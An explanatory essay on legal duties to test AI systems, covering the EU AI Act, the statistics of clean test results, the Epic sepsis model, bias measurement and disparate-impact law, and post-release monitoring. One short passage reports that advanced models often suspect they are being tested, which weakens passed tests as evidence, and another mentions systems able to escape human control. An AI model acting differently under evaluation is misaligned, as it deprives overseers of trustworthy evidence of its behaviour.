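The technical documentation must include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed, and the provider must keep it for ten years. Article 15 also requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A control room could then compare the declared miss rate with the rate it observes.

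Finally, someone must decide whether to release the program. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including emergency calls, hiring and credit, the provider does. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes an internal procedure for these uses that does not involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has followed harmonised standards, and AI in regulated products goes through the product's usual assessment.

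Even where a notified body takes part, it may do little testing of its own. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes how the body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The body can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. National arrangements for these assessments were also late, which the European Union gave as another reason for amending the Act in 2026.

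### General-purpose models

Much of this procedure does not fit a large language model, which has no single intended use. Article 55 applies instead to general-purpose models with systemic risk. By default, these include any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models against attack.

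Article 55 does not require the provider to set pass marks in advance, and the provider needs nobody's approval to release the model. The article requires cybersecurity but does not mention accuracy or robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in both Article 55 and Article 15.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project, told a parliamentary committee that testing a general model can be extremely challenging. It recommended that thorough, continuing evaluation in the actual context of use become the standard, especially where the stakes are high. In the emergency example, a company that builds its call-sorter on someone else's language model would still have to test the finished program on emergency calls. The model developer's evaluations might show that the model rarely helps people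 make weapons, but they would reveal little about whether it can recognise a caller too short of breath to speak.

### What a clean result proves

Even if the program flags all 3,000 urgent calls in its test, the result could be due to luck, and the program may still have a low failure rate. Statisticians often describe this uncertainty with a 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that would still produce a test with no misses at least 5% of the time.

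If the program misses each urgent call with probability p, and the calls are independent, the chance of no misses in n calls is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

For 3,000 urgent calls without a miss, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If control rooms across Europe used the program on 10 million urgent calls, the test could not rule out nearly 10,000 missed emergencies, though the true number may be far lower, or even zero. The company would need 3 million urgent calls without a miss to bring the bound down to ten misses in 10 million.

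A single miss in 3,000 calls raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and the company would need about 4,750 calls in total, with no further misses, to get back to 1 in 1,000. Even a good program can fall short of this standard on the first 3,000 calls. One that misses only 1 call in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still miss at least one of them about 26% of the time.

A developer that fails this way will want to try again, and retries weaken the evidence. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its program, each on 3,000 fresh calls, and every version has a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 calls. There is a 64% chance that at least one version passes without a miss. A court that saw only that version's report would be badly misled, so the Act's requirement that the provider keep all the test reports matters.

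The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 calls concern only 300 incidents, and the program gets all the calls about an incident right or all of them wrong, the test contains only 300 independent trials and the upper bound rises to 1 in 100. However many calls are tested, the bound holds only for calls like those in the test. A test on 3,000 recordings from Munich can't reliably bound the error rate in a rural control room where callers speak in dialect over bad connections.

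Some advanced models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, reported in December 2026 that recent models often have this suspicion. Suspicion does not prove that a model changed its behaviour, but it makes a passed test weaker evidence of how the model will act in ordinary use. A failed test is still good evidence against the model.

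### The Epic sepsis model

A model's performance for customers can differ greatly from its developer's figures, as happened with a sepsis model used in American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, but few outsiders had checked how well it worked.

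In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores the model had produced with what happened to the patients. They used the records of 27,697 adults who had been in the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, a total of 38,455 stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these stays.

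Their main measure was the area under the curve. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At a score that hospitals might use to trigger an alert, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these patients had sepsis, so seven alerts in eight were false. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, two thirds of all those who had it. It flagged some patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference, but they made up just 7% of all patients with sepsis.

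The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures is more likely to exist because Epic had measured something different than because of sample size, since the study covered thousands of cases. Epic's definition of sepsis relied partly on billing codes, which staff enter after treatment and which reflect what the doctors recognised, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The patients and the hospital also differed from those in Epic's data.

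Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals do before they use the model. But in October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, shows why the antibiotics mattered. Using about 77,000 stays, the researchers found that the original model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay. The score fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood test for infection.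 The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which is of little use to a doctor who does not yet suspect it.

Testing could have revealed most of these problems before the model went on sale. The model was meant to warn doctors early, so the test should have counted only early predictions, at hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. The Michigan researchers needed only old patient records. A rule that required testing but let the developer define success might not have helped, because Epic could have pointed to its own reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

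### Testing and tort liability

*A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geistfeld, 2017) proposes a twice-as-safe standard for self-driving cars. A carmaker would meet its tort duty on the safety of the design if its fleet reached the standard in testing before sale. Geistfeld treats the fleet as one very experienced driver because every car with the same software drives in the same way. The carmaker would also have to tell buyers about the remaining risk, for instance through the cost of insuring the car. It would stay liable if a bug made the software malfunction or if hackers got in. Geistfeld wanted federal regulators to adopt the same requirements so that carmakers would not face different rules in each state.

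This gives carmakers a strong reason to test, and a clearer target than reasonable care. But collecting enough evidence before sale is difficult. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the 3/n rule to American roads, where about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier. A hundred test cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Showing that they were twice as safe would take 25 years, and one death would prolong the test.

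A carmaker could finish testing sooner by counting crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are much more common. But a car might avoid many minor crashes and still cause more fatal ones. Geistfeld's approach therefore seems best suited to frequent failures. For rare and severe failures, passing a test should count in the developer's favour but not settle the case.

In the 2019 essay *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development*, Pasquale argues that developers should owe duties about training data that is inaccurate or inappropriate. Medical records contain plenty of inaccurate data. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a heart condition), or either of two drugs. Data can be inappropriate because it represents the population badly, or because someone obtained it illegally, as when a hiring program uses stolen medical records to predict applicants' health.

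Pasquale would require developers to record where their data came from, as good practice under American health privacy law already requires of hospitals. Suppose a vendor builds voice recognition software for a critical use in 2025 with a database from 2020, although newer databases cover more accents. A court could fault the vendor for not using a newer database, but without a record of the data's source, nobody would know where to look for the problem. Pasquale would also make firms compensate people harmed by their use of faulty data, and firms that used such data repeatedly or wilfully would pay punitive damages as well.

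Vendors will probably prefer to print a warning that their data may contain errors. Pasquale replies by analogy with food poisoning cases, in which courts have recognised that customers reasonably expect pure ingredients. Courts may not be able to develop these duties alone, because most such disputes settle before a judge explains what care was required. Pasquale therefore wants regulators to write the data standards and courts to draw on them. The essay also suggests certification and testing for some AI-driven devices, like the US scheme for electronic health records. That scheme led eClinicalWorks, a records vendor, to pay $155 million in 2017 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its software and concealed flaws.

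These duties can catch faults that an accuracy test would miss. Pasquale cites a doctor's warning about a program that recommends against transplants for poorer patients because past records show that they do worse afterward. If the developer tests the program on more records from the same hospitals, its predictions may well be right, because poorer patients still struggle to get follow-up care. The error is treating that pattern as a reason to refuse the operation. Good data records would help a reviewer ask why those patients did worse, though they would not reveal the error automatically. Clean data does not replace testing, because a model can learn the wrong lesson from accurate records.

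### Who judges the results

The AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems judge their own tests. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, regards this as a serious weakness. Wachter blames lobbying by large technology companies and member states for the law's overreliance on self-regulation and self-certification, and calls for third-party assessments and external audits. Self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because a company that has spent years on a product chooses the pass mark and decides whether a disappointing result is bad enough to delay the sale.

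The sepsis case supports Wachter's argument because outsiders found the fault, but they found it by checking the model's scores against their own patients' records. An assessor who only read Epic's documentation might have seen a respectable performance figure and a plausible method. Outside review is therefore much more useful if the reviewer can test the system on data that the developer has never handled.

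Andrew Tutt would go further and give the decision to the state. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes a federal agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. It would classify algorithms by their complexity and the harm they could do. Most would face light rules or none. Developers could not sell the most dangerous algorithms until trials had shown them to be safe and effective.

An agency could set its own definition of success and compare rival products on the same data. It would also see failed tests that a company might not disclose. The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug stays chemically the same after approval, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks. An agency that had to approve each version would soon have a long queue. Delay also has drawbacks, as critics of the precautionary principle point out. Approval makes most sense for systems with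 a fixed purpose and serious consequences if they fail, such as the emergency call program. For a general-purpose model, an agency would first have to decide what the model should be effective at.

The United Kingdom has no agency that approves AI systems and no general duty to test them. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). According to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block those whose risks they consider unacceptable. The AI Security Institute has no statutory powers, and developers deal with it voluntarily. Computer Weekly reported in February 2026 that regulators had told the committee at a hearing that neither Ofcom, which regulates communications, nor the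 data protection regulator could refuse or pre-approve a new AI product. At the same hearing, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, compared AI with medicines and said that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator.

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee recommended requiring approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights before anyone can supply or deploy them. Everyone in the supply chain would also owe due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to find and prevent harm. The committee thought the EU's Act a useful starting point for defining these duties. The committee would also ban the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to escape human control. The recommendations do not include draft clauses,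 so they do not specify what evidence approval would require. If Parliament copied the EU's procedure unchanged, most developers would assess themselves, which is hard to reconcile with prior approval.

In November 2026 a second parliamentary committee reached a similar view about the most advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety law, including no safety evidence before release, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, and no legal right for the government to examine models. The committee suggested several measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. By then the government's deadline for answering the human rights committee had passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

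Healthcare may get a form of approval sooner. An independent commission reported in September 2026 on how Britain should regulate medical AI. Makers themselves declare many AI devices to be Class I, the lowest-risk category, according to the health technology news site HTN. The commission thought some of these might need more than self-registration before use. It also proposed approval in stages. According to the government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the model would receive fuller authorisation once there was evidence that it was safe and worked in practice.

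Staged approval helps to reveal rare failures, which may appear only across a large number of cases. A group of hospitals can supply tens of thousands of real cases within months, more than many developers could assemble for a test, while doctors check each result. The first patients still bear the risk of any fault that earlier tests missed, and they are safe only if the supervising doctors have time to question the system's results and overrule them.

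## Testing for bias and searching for fairer alternatives

After a tester sorts a system's results by group, as the vendors of facial analysis software could have done, someone has to decide which differences matter. This is hard because common measures of bias can conflict.

### How bias is measured

The simplest measure compares how often a system favours each group. Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and picks 400 from A and 280 from B for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 28%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.70.

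In 1978, four US federal agencies set a benchmark for this ratio in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected group leads to markedly worse outcomes for that group. An employer whose tool falls below 0.80 can still defend the tool as necessary for the job, and a smaller gap can count against the employer if it is statistically and practically significant. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools use the same kind of ratio.

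Sample size matters too. If the tool had screened only 50 people from each group and picked 20 and 14, the ratio would again be 0.70. But a tool with the same true selection rate for both groups would produce a gap at least that large by chance about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap that large would almost never happen.

The employer may reply that fewer of group B's applicants were suitable. Suppose 500 applicants in group A and 300 in group B would do the job well. The tool picks 70% of the suitable applicants in each group (350 and 210) and 10% of the unsuitable ones, so its error rates are the same for both groups. Yet 88% of the people it picks from group A are suitable, compared with 75% from group B. This breaches a third standard, calibration, which requires that people with the same result have the same chance of success, whatever their group.

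The developer could fix that by requiring a higher score from group B. Suppose the tool then picks 200 people from group B, of whom 175 are suitable. Its picks are now equally reliable for both groups, but it rejects more of group B's suitable applicants, and the selection ratio falls to 0.50.

Suppose a second model, trained on the same records, picks 368 people from group A and 312 from group B, so the employer still holds 680 interviews. The ratio is 0.85, above the guideline, and the model is almost as accurate as the first.

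| | First model | First model, higher bar for B | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A and B | 40% and 28% | 40% and 20% | 37% and 31% |
| Selection ratio | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Suitable applicants picked, A and B | 70% and 70% | 70% and 58% | 66% and 76% |
| Unsuitable applicants picked, A and B | 10% and 10% | 10% and 4% | 8% and 12% |
| Share of picks who are suitable, A and B | 88% and 75% | 88% and 88% | 89% and 73% |
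| Overall accuracy | 82% | 82.5% | 81.5% |

No column has equal figures in every row, and better engineering would not normally change that. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are suitable. If a tool picks a fraction t of the group's suitable members and a fraction f of its unsuitable members, the share of its picks who are suitable is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). When t and f are the same for both groups, this share is higher for the group with the higher base rate, unless the tool never picks an unsuitable person.

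*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved results of this kind. Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

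A legal duty to avoid bias must specify how bias is measured. Otherwise, a developer can report whichever measure makes its system look fairest, and a claimant can sue over whichever makes it look most biased. Selection rates are easy to calculate and do not require judging who was suitable, but they do not account for real differences between applicants. Error rates and calibration do, but only if the records of who was suitable are reliable.

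### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The records can mislead even when every entry is correct, as Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), a study of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. At one large teaching hospital, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically considered, and others above the 55th were referred to their doctor for a decision.

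The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 with their medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. In a simulation that removed this gap, the Black share of patients above the automatic threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

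The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But American hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally sick white patient, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm's cost predictions were roughly equally accurate for both groups, so it would have passed a bias test that compared predicted and actual costs.

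The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's maker, which confirmed the bias in a national sample of 3.7 million patients. Combining predictions of health and cost cut the measured bias by 84%. The study measured which patients the models would have selected and did not test whether the change made anyone healthier. It is still unusually good evidence that, once somebody has looked for a bias, a developer can greatly reduce it by changing one decision.

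### The argument for a duty to search

American law does not yet clearly require the developer or the employer to find the second hiring model. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparate impact.

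On the usual reading, then, a rejected applicant has to find the second model. Few could, because they would need the training data, each past applicant's group, and enough computing power and skill to build alternative models.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that the law should require companies that build and use predictive models for employment, housing and credit to search for less discriminatory ones. The argument depends on model multiplicity, computer scientists' term for the fact that almost any prediction problem has many different models that are about equally accurate. If the best achievable model misjudges one person in ten, there can be ten equally accurate models, each wrong about a different person. The choice of model can therefore affect how much of the error falls on a particular group. The article concludes that in nearly every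 case where a model has a disparate impact, there is an equally accurate model with a smaller disparate impact.

The simple count overstates how much choice a developer has. There are about 17 trillion ways to distribute ten errors among 100 people, but most of them match no pattern a real model could learn from the data. More persuasive evidence comes from practice, where developers make dozens of choices about which records to use, which facts about a person to include, how to handle missing entries and what to predict. Each choice rules out some models, and a developer who tracks only accuracy has no reason to notice which of them would have been fairer.

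Black and colleagues propose two ways to enforce the duty. A defendant in a disparate-impact case would have to show, as part of proving business necessity, that it made a reasonable search for fairer alternatives before using the model. New regulations would require companies to search for fairer models and adopt them. No court had ruled on such a duty when the article appeared, but Black and colleagues cite appeal court decisions from the 1970s in which an employer's defence depended partly on whether it had a workable alternative.

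In a reasonable search, the developer would first collect or estimate data on which groups people belong to. American lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race for ordinary loans, so they often infer it from surnames and addresses. The developer would then measure disparate impact before release and at intervals afterwards, vary its choices to look for fairer alternatives, and adopt a suitable one if it found one. It would also have to record what it tried and why it stopped.

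*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that several federal and state agencies had already told firms to search for less discriminatory alternatives while developing algorithms.

### Objections and replies

Black and colleagues argue that a developer need only show that it made a reasonable effort to find a fairer model, judged by the cost of each step, good practice in the industry and the severity of the disparity. It can never show that no fairer model exists, because it can always train one more. Courts make the same kind of judgement about reasonable effort in negligence cases. Comparing alternatives is also easier for algorithms than for, say, interview policies, because a developer can run two models on the same applicants and count the results.

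The cost of searching for fairer alternatives depends heavily on the system. Retraining a small hiring model takes minutes, whereas retraining a large language model could cost millions of dollars. A company that builds a screening tool on someone else's language model could still vary the instructions and information it gives the model, and the cut-off score, at little cost. A duty scaled to cost would require only those steps.

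Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe four limits on the search in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. One is that finding the fairest model at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Another is that base rates limit the available combinations of accuracy and selection ratio. In the hiring example, a perfect tool would pick all 500 suitable applicants from group A and all 300 from group B, a ratio of 0.60. The second model reaches 0.85 only because it makes mistakes. As tools improve, they will leave less room for fairer alternatives of this kind, unless the records of who is suitable are wrong.

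The other two limits are more practical. A model that looks fairer on past applicants may not be fairer on new ones, so the developer has to test the chosen model again on fresh data. An alternative that meets the company's needs can also leave the people it was meant to help worse off, for example by approving them for loans they can't repay. The researchers do not consider these limits good reasons to avoid searching. They also found methods that need little computation and work well in practice, though they cannot guarantee the best answer.

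Later research offers a rule for when to stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) sets an upper bound on how much a developer could gain by continuing to retrain its model with different random settings. The developer could show this bound to a court. A simpler version uses the 3/n rule from safety testing. If a developer retrains a model 60 times and keeps the fairest version that is accurate enough, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 20 further attempts would produce a better one. This applies only to random retraining. Sixty versions of the health algorithm that all predicted cost would have had the same fault, and a developer that judged candidates by how well they predicted cost would probably have rejected the fix.

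Developers must also decide how close in accuracy two models must be to count as equivalent. Black and colleagues give accuracy rates of 97.8989% and 97.8990% as an example, but accept that the acceptable gap depends on the use. The hiring models differ by half a percentage point. In a test on 2,000 people, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 0.9 points, so the employer could not be sure that the first model was more accurate. Disputes over such gaps are hard to settle. An outside monitor of the online lender Upstart found an alternative with smaller disparities, and Black and colleagues present the search as a success. But in its final report in 2024, the monitor said the two sides could not agree on whether Upstart should adopt it.

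The most serious legal objection is that choosing a model because of its effect on racial groups is itself racial discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, takes this view of race-neutral measures adopted to change the racial balance. It relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case in which the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case over the exam.

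This objection is decisive against the higher bar for group B in the table. In 1991, Congress banned the use of different cut-off scores for different races in employment tests, and a lower bar for group B would be just as unlawful. The objection is much weaker against the second model, which applies the same rule to everyone. The firefighters in *Ricci* had taken the exam and lost promotions because of their race, whereas a developer choosing between two models before release takes away nothing that anyone has already earned. The Supreme Court also said in *Ricci* that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. The Office of Legal Counsel does not discuss this passage. Some of group A's applicants would still lose interviews they would have got under the first model. But when the two models are nearly equally accurate, it is hard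 to say that either set of applicants had the better claim, though the present Supreme Court might disagree.

### Federal policy on disparate impact

The doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work, and both excluded Black applicants more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII even if the company had not meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991.

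In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281). On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion, requested by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. In the office's view, disparate impact is only a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer only has to show that its practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose. A claimant must prove that an alternative would work "just as well", taking cost into account, and loses if that is reasonably debatable.

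On that test, an applicant rejected by the first hiring model would almost certainly lose. The employer could say that the tool helps it choose good workers, and that whether half a point of accuracy matters is at least debatable. The opinion is therefore nearly the opposite of the duty Black and colleagues propose, because a company would gain nothing in court by looking for alternatives. The office's concern about quotas is reasonable if any disparity is enough for liability, but Title VII already lets employers justify their practices, and searching for equally good models doesn't require a quota.

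Agencies have since withdrawn much of their guidance and regulation. On 30 June the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), and former agency leaders warned that the opinion put employers at risk. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was ending its disparate-impact rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July and the health department later in the year, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceeded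 its authority and effectively made companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

These withdrawals have different legal effects. The transport, education and health rules implemented Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI, so only agency rules prohibited it, and a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped individuals from suing under those rules. Rescinding them removes the protection almost entirely. A hospital that used a program like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied would now face little legal risk under Title VI unless someone could prove intent to discriminate.

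Title VII is different because the rule is in the statute. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the employment law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the June opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. Private claims and claims under state law survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The opinion also doesn't apply to age discrimination. The Uniform Guidelines were still in effect in June, but the EEOC later sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines. Without them, employers would lose the official four-fifths benchmark, though courts could still consider the same statistics.

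Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring. Burrows argues that a program that scores CVs should be judged like any other screening device, by whether it measures what the job requires. Proving intent is especially difficult when a model has learned a pattern that nobody chose. A law limited to intentional discrimination would miss most bias of the kind found in the health algorithm.

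### Colorado's duty and its repeal

Colorado came closest in the United States to imposing a general duty to prevent algorithmic bias. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general. Developers would also have had to report known risks.

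The duty never took effect. The law was due to apply from February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged the law in court, and the state suspended enforcement (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On 14 May, SB 26-189 repealed and replaced the law (LawFuel, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

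The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. The remaining duties mostly concern information and review, as 葉 (2026) explains in the Taiwanese news article *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and its known limitations. Deployers must notify people before using a system for an important decision such as hiring, lending or housing. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for a meaningful human review or have incorrect data corrected.

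Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, is a retreat on bias testing, although PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift of focus from the technology to its results. An applicant whom the first hiring model rejects will learn that a program was involved and can ask a person to review the decision. That may correct one decision, but the reviewer sees only one application and cannot tell that the model picks 28% of one group and 40% of another. The law does not require anyone to calculate those figures. Because developers must disclose only known limitations, one that never tests for bias has less to disclose. A careful company still has some reason to test, since discrimination remains unlawful under other state laws.

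The details were unsettled in late 2026. The attorney general's department issued revised draft rules on 6 October and said it would initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise was not binding. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

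### Bias testing under the EU AI Act

The EU has kept an explicit duty to look for bias. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, this duty does not apply yet.

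The article does not specify whether to measure bias by selection rates, error rates or calibration, sets no threshold like four-fifths, and does not mention searching for alternative models. A regulator might come close to requiring a search through Article 9, which obliges providers to reduce risks to fundamental rights as far as technically feasible. A provider that knew about the second hiring model and sold the first would struggle to show that it had met this requirement. A provider that had never looked for an alternative would be in a better position, unless regulators or the technical standards treat searching as part of the duty.

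Testing for bias also requires data that European law restricts. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault only because the hospital had recorded each patient's race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. Sex and age are not on that list, so providers can more easily test for bias based on them.

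As an exception, the original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use such data, but only where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They had to restrict access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this exception into a new article and widening it, so that deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, could also use sensitive data to look for bias. The Commission also wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The European Parliament and the member states accepted the wider exception in the July 2026 amendments but kept the stricter test. An employer that buys a hiring tool can therefore use its own applicants' ethnic origin to check the tool for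 bias, if it has that data and no less intrusive method would work. The exception does not require this check, and applicants may reasonably hesitate to tell an employer their ethnic origin so that it can test its software.

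## Monitoring performance after release

An employer that checks a hiring tool for bias in January may have different applicants by June, and the tool itself may have changed. A duty to monitor is meant to catch such changes.

### How a tested system goes wrong

The inputs to a model often change after release. When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, hospitals cancelled routine operations and filled up with patients who had the new disease. Andrew Wong and colleagues measured the effect on Epic's sepsis model in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). Nobody had altered the model, but within weeks the number of sepsis alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of hospital patients fell by 35%. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched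 the alerts off that April. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because the remaining patients were probably sicker on average and the study didn't count errors. But staff still had more than twice as many alerts per patient to deal with.

A change of users can do similar damage. Suppose a program that checks photographs of moles catches 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless moles. In a specialist clinic where one mole in ten is cancerous, half of its alarms are right. If the company sells it to family doctors, for whom one mole in a hundred is cancerous, only one alarm in twelve is right, although the program is as good at spotting cancer as before.

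The right answer for a given input can change too, which specialists call concept drift. A hiring program may have learned that people who write polished cover letters tend to do good work. Once most applicants use a chatbot to write the letter, polish is a very weak sign of good work.

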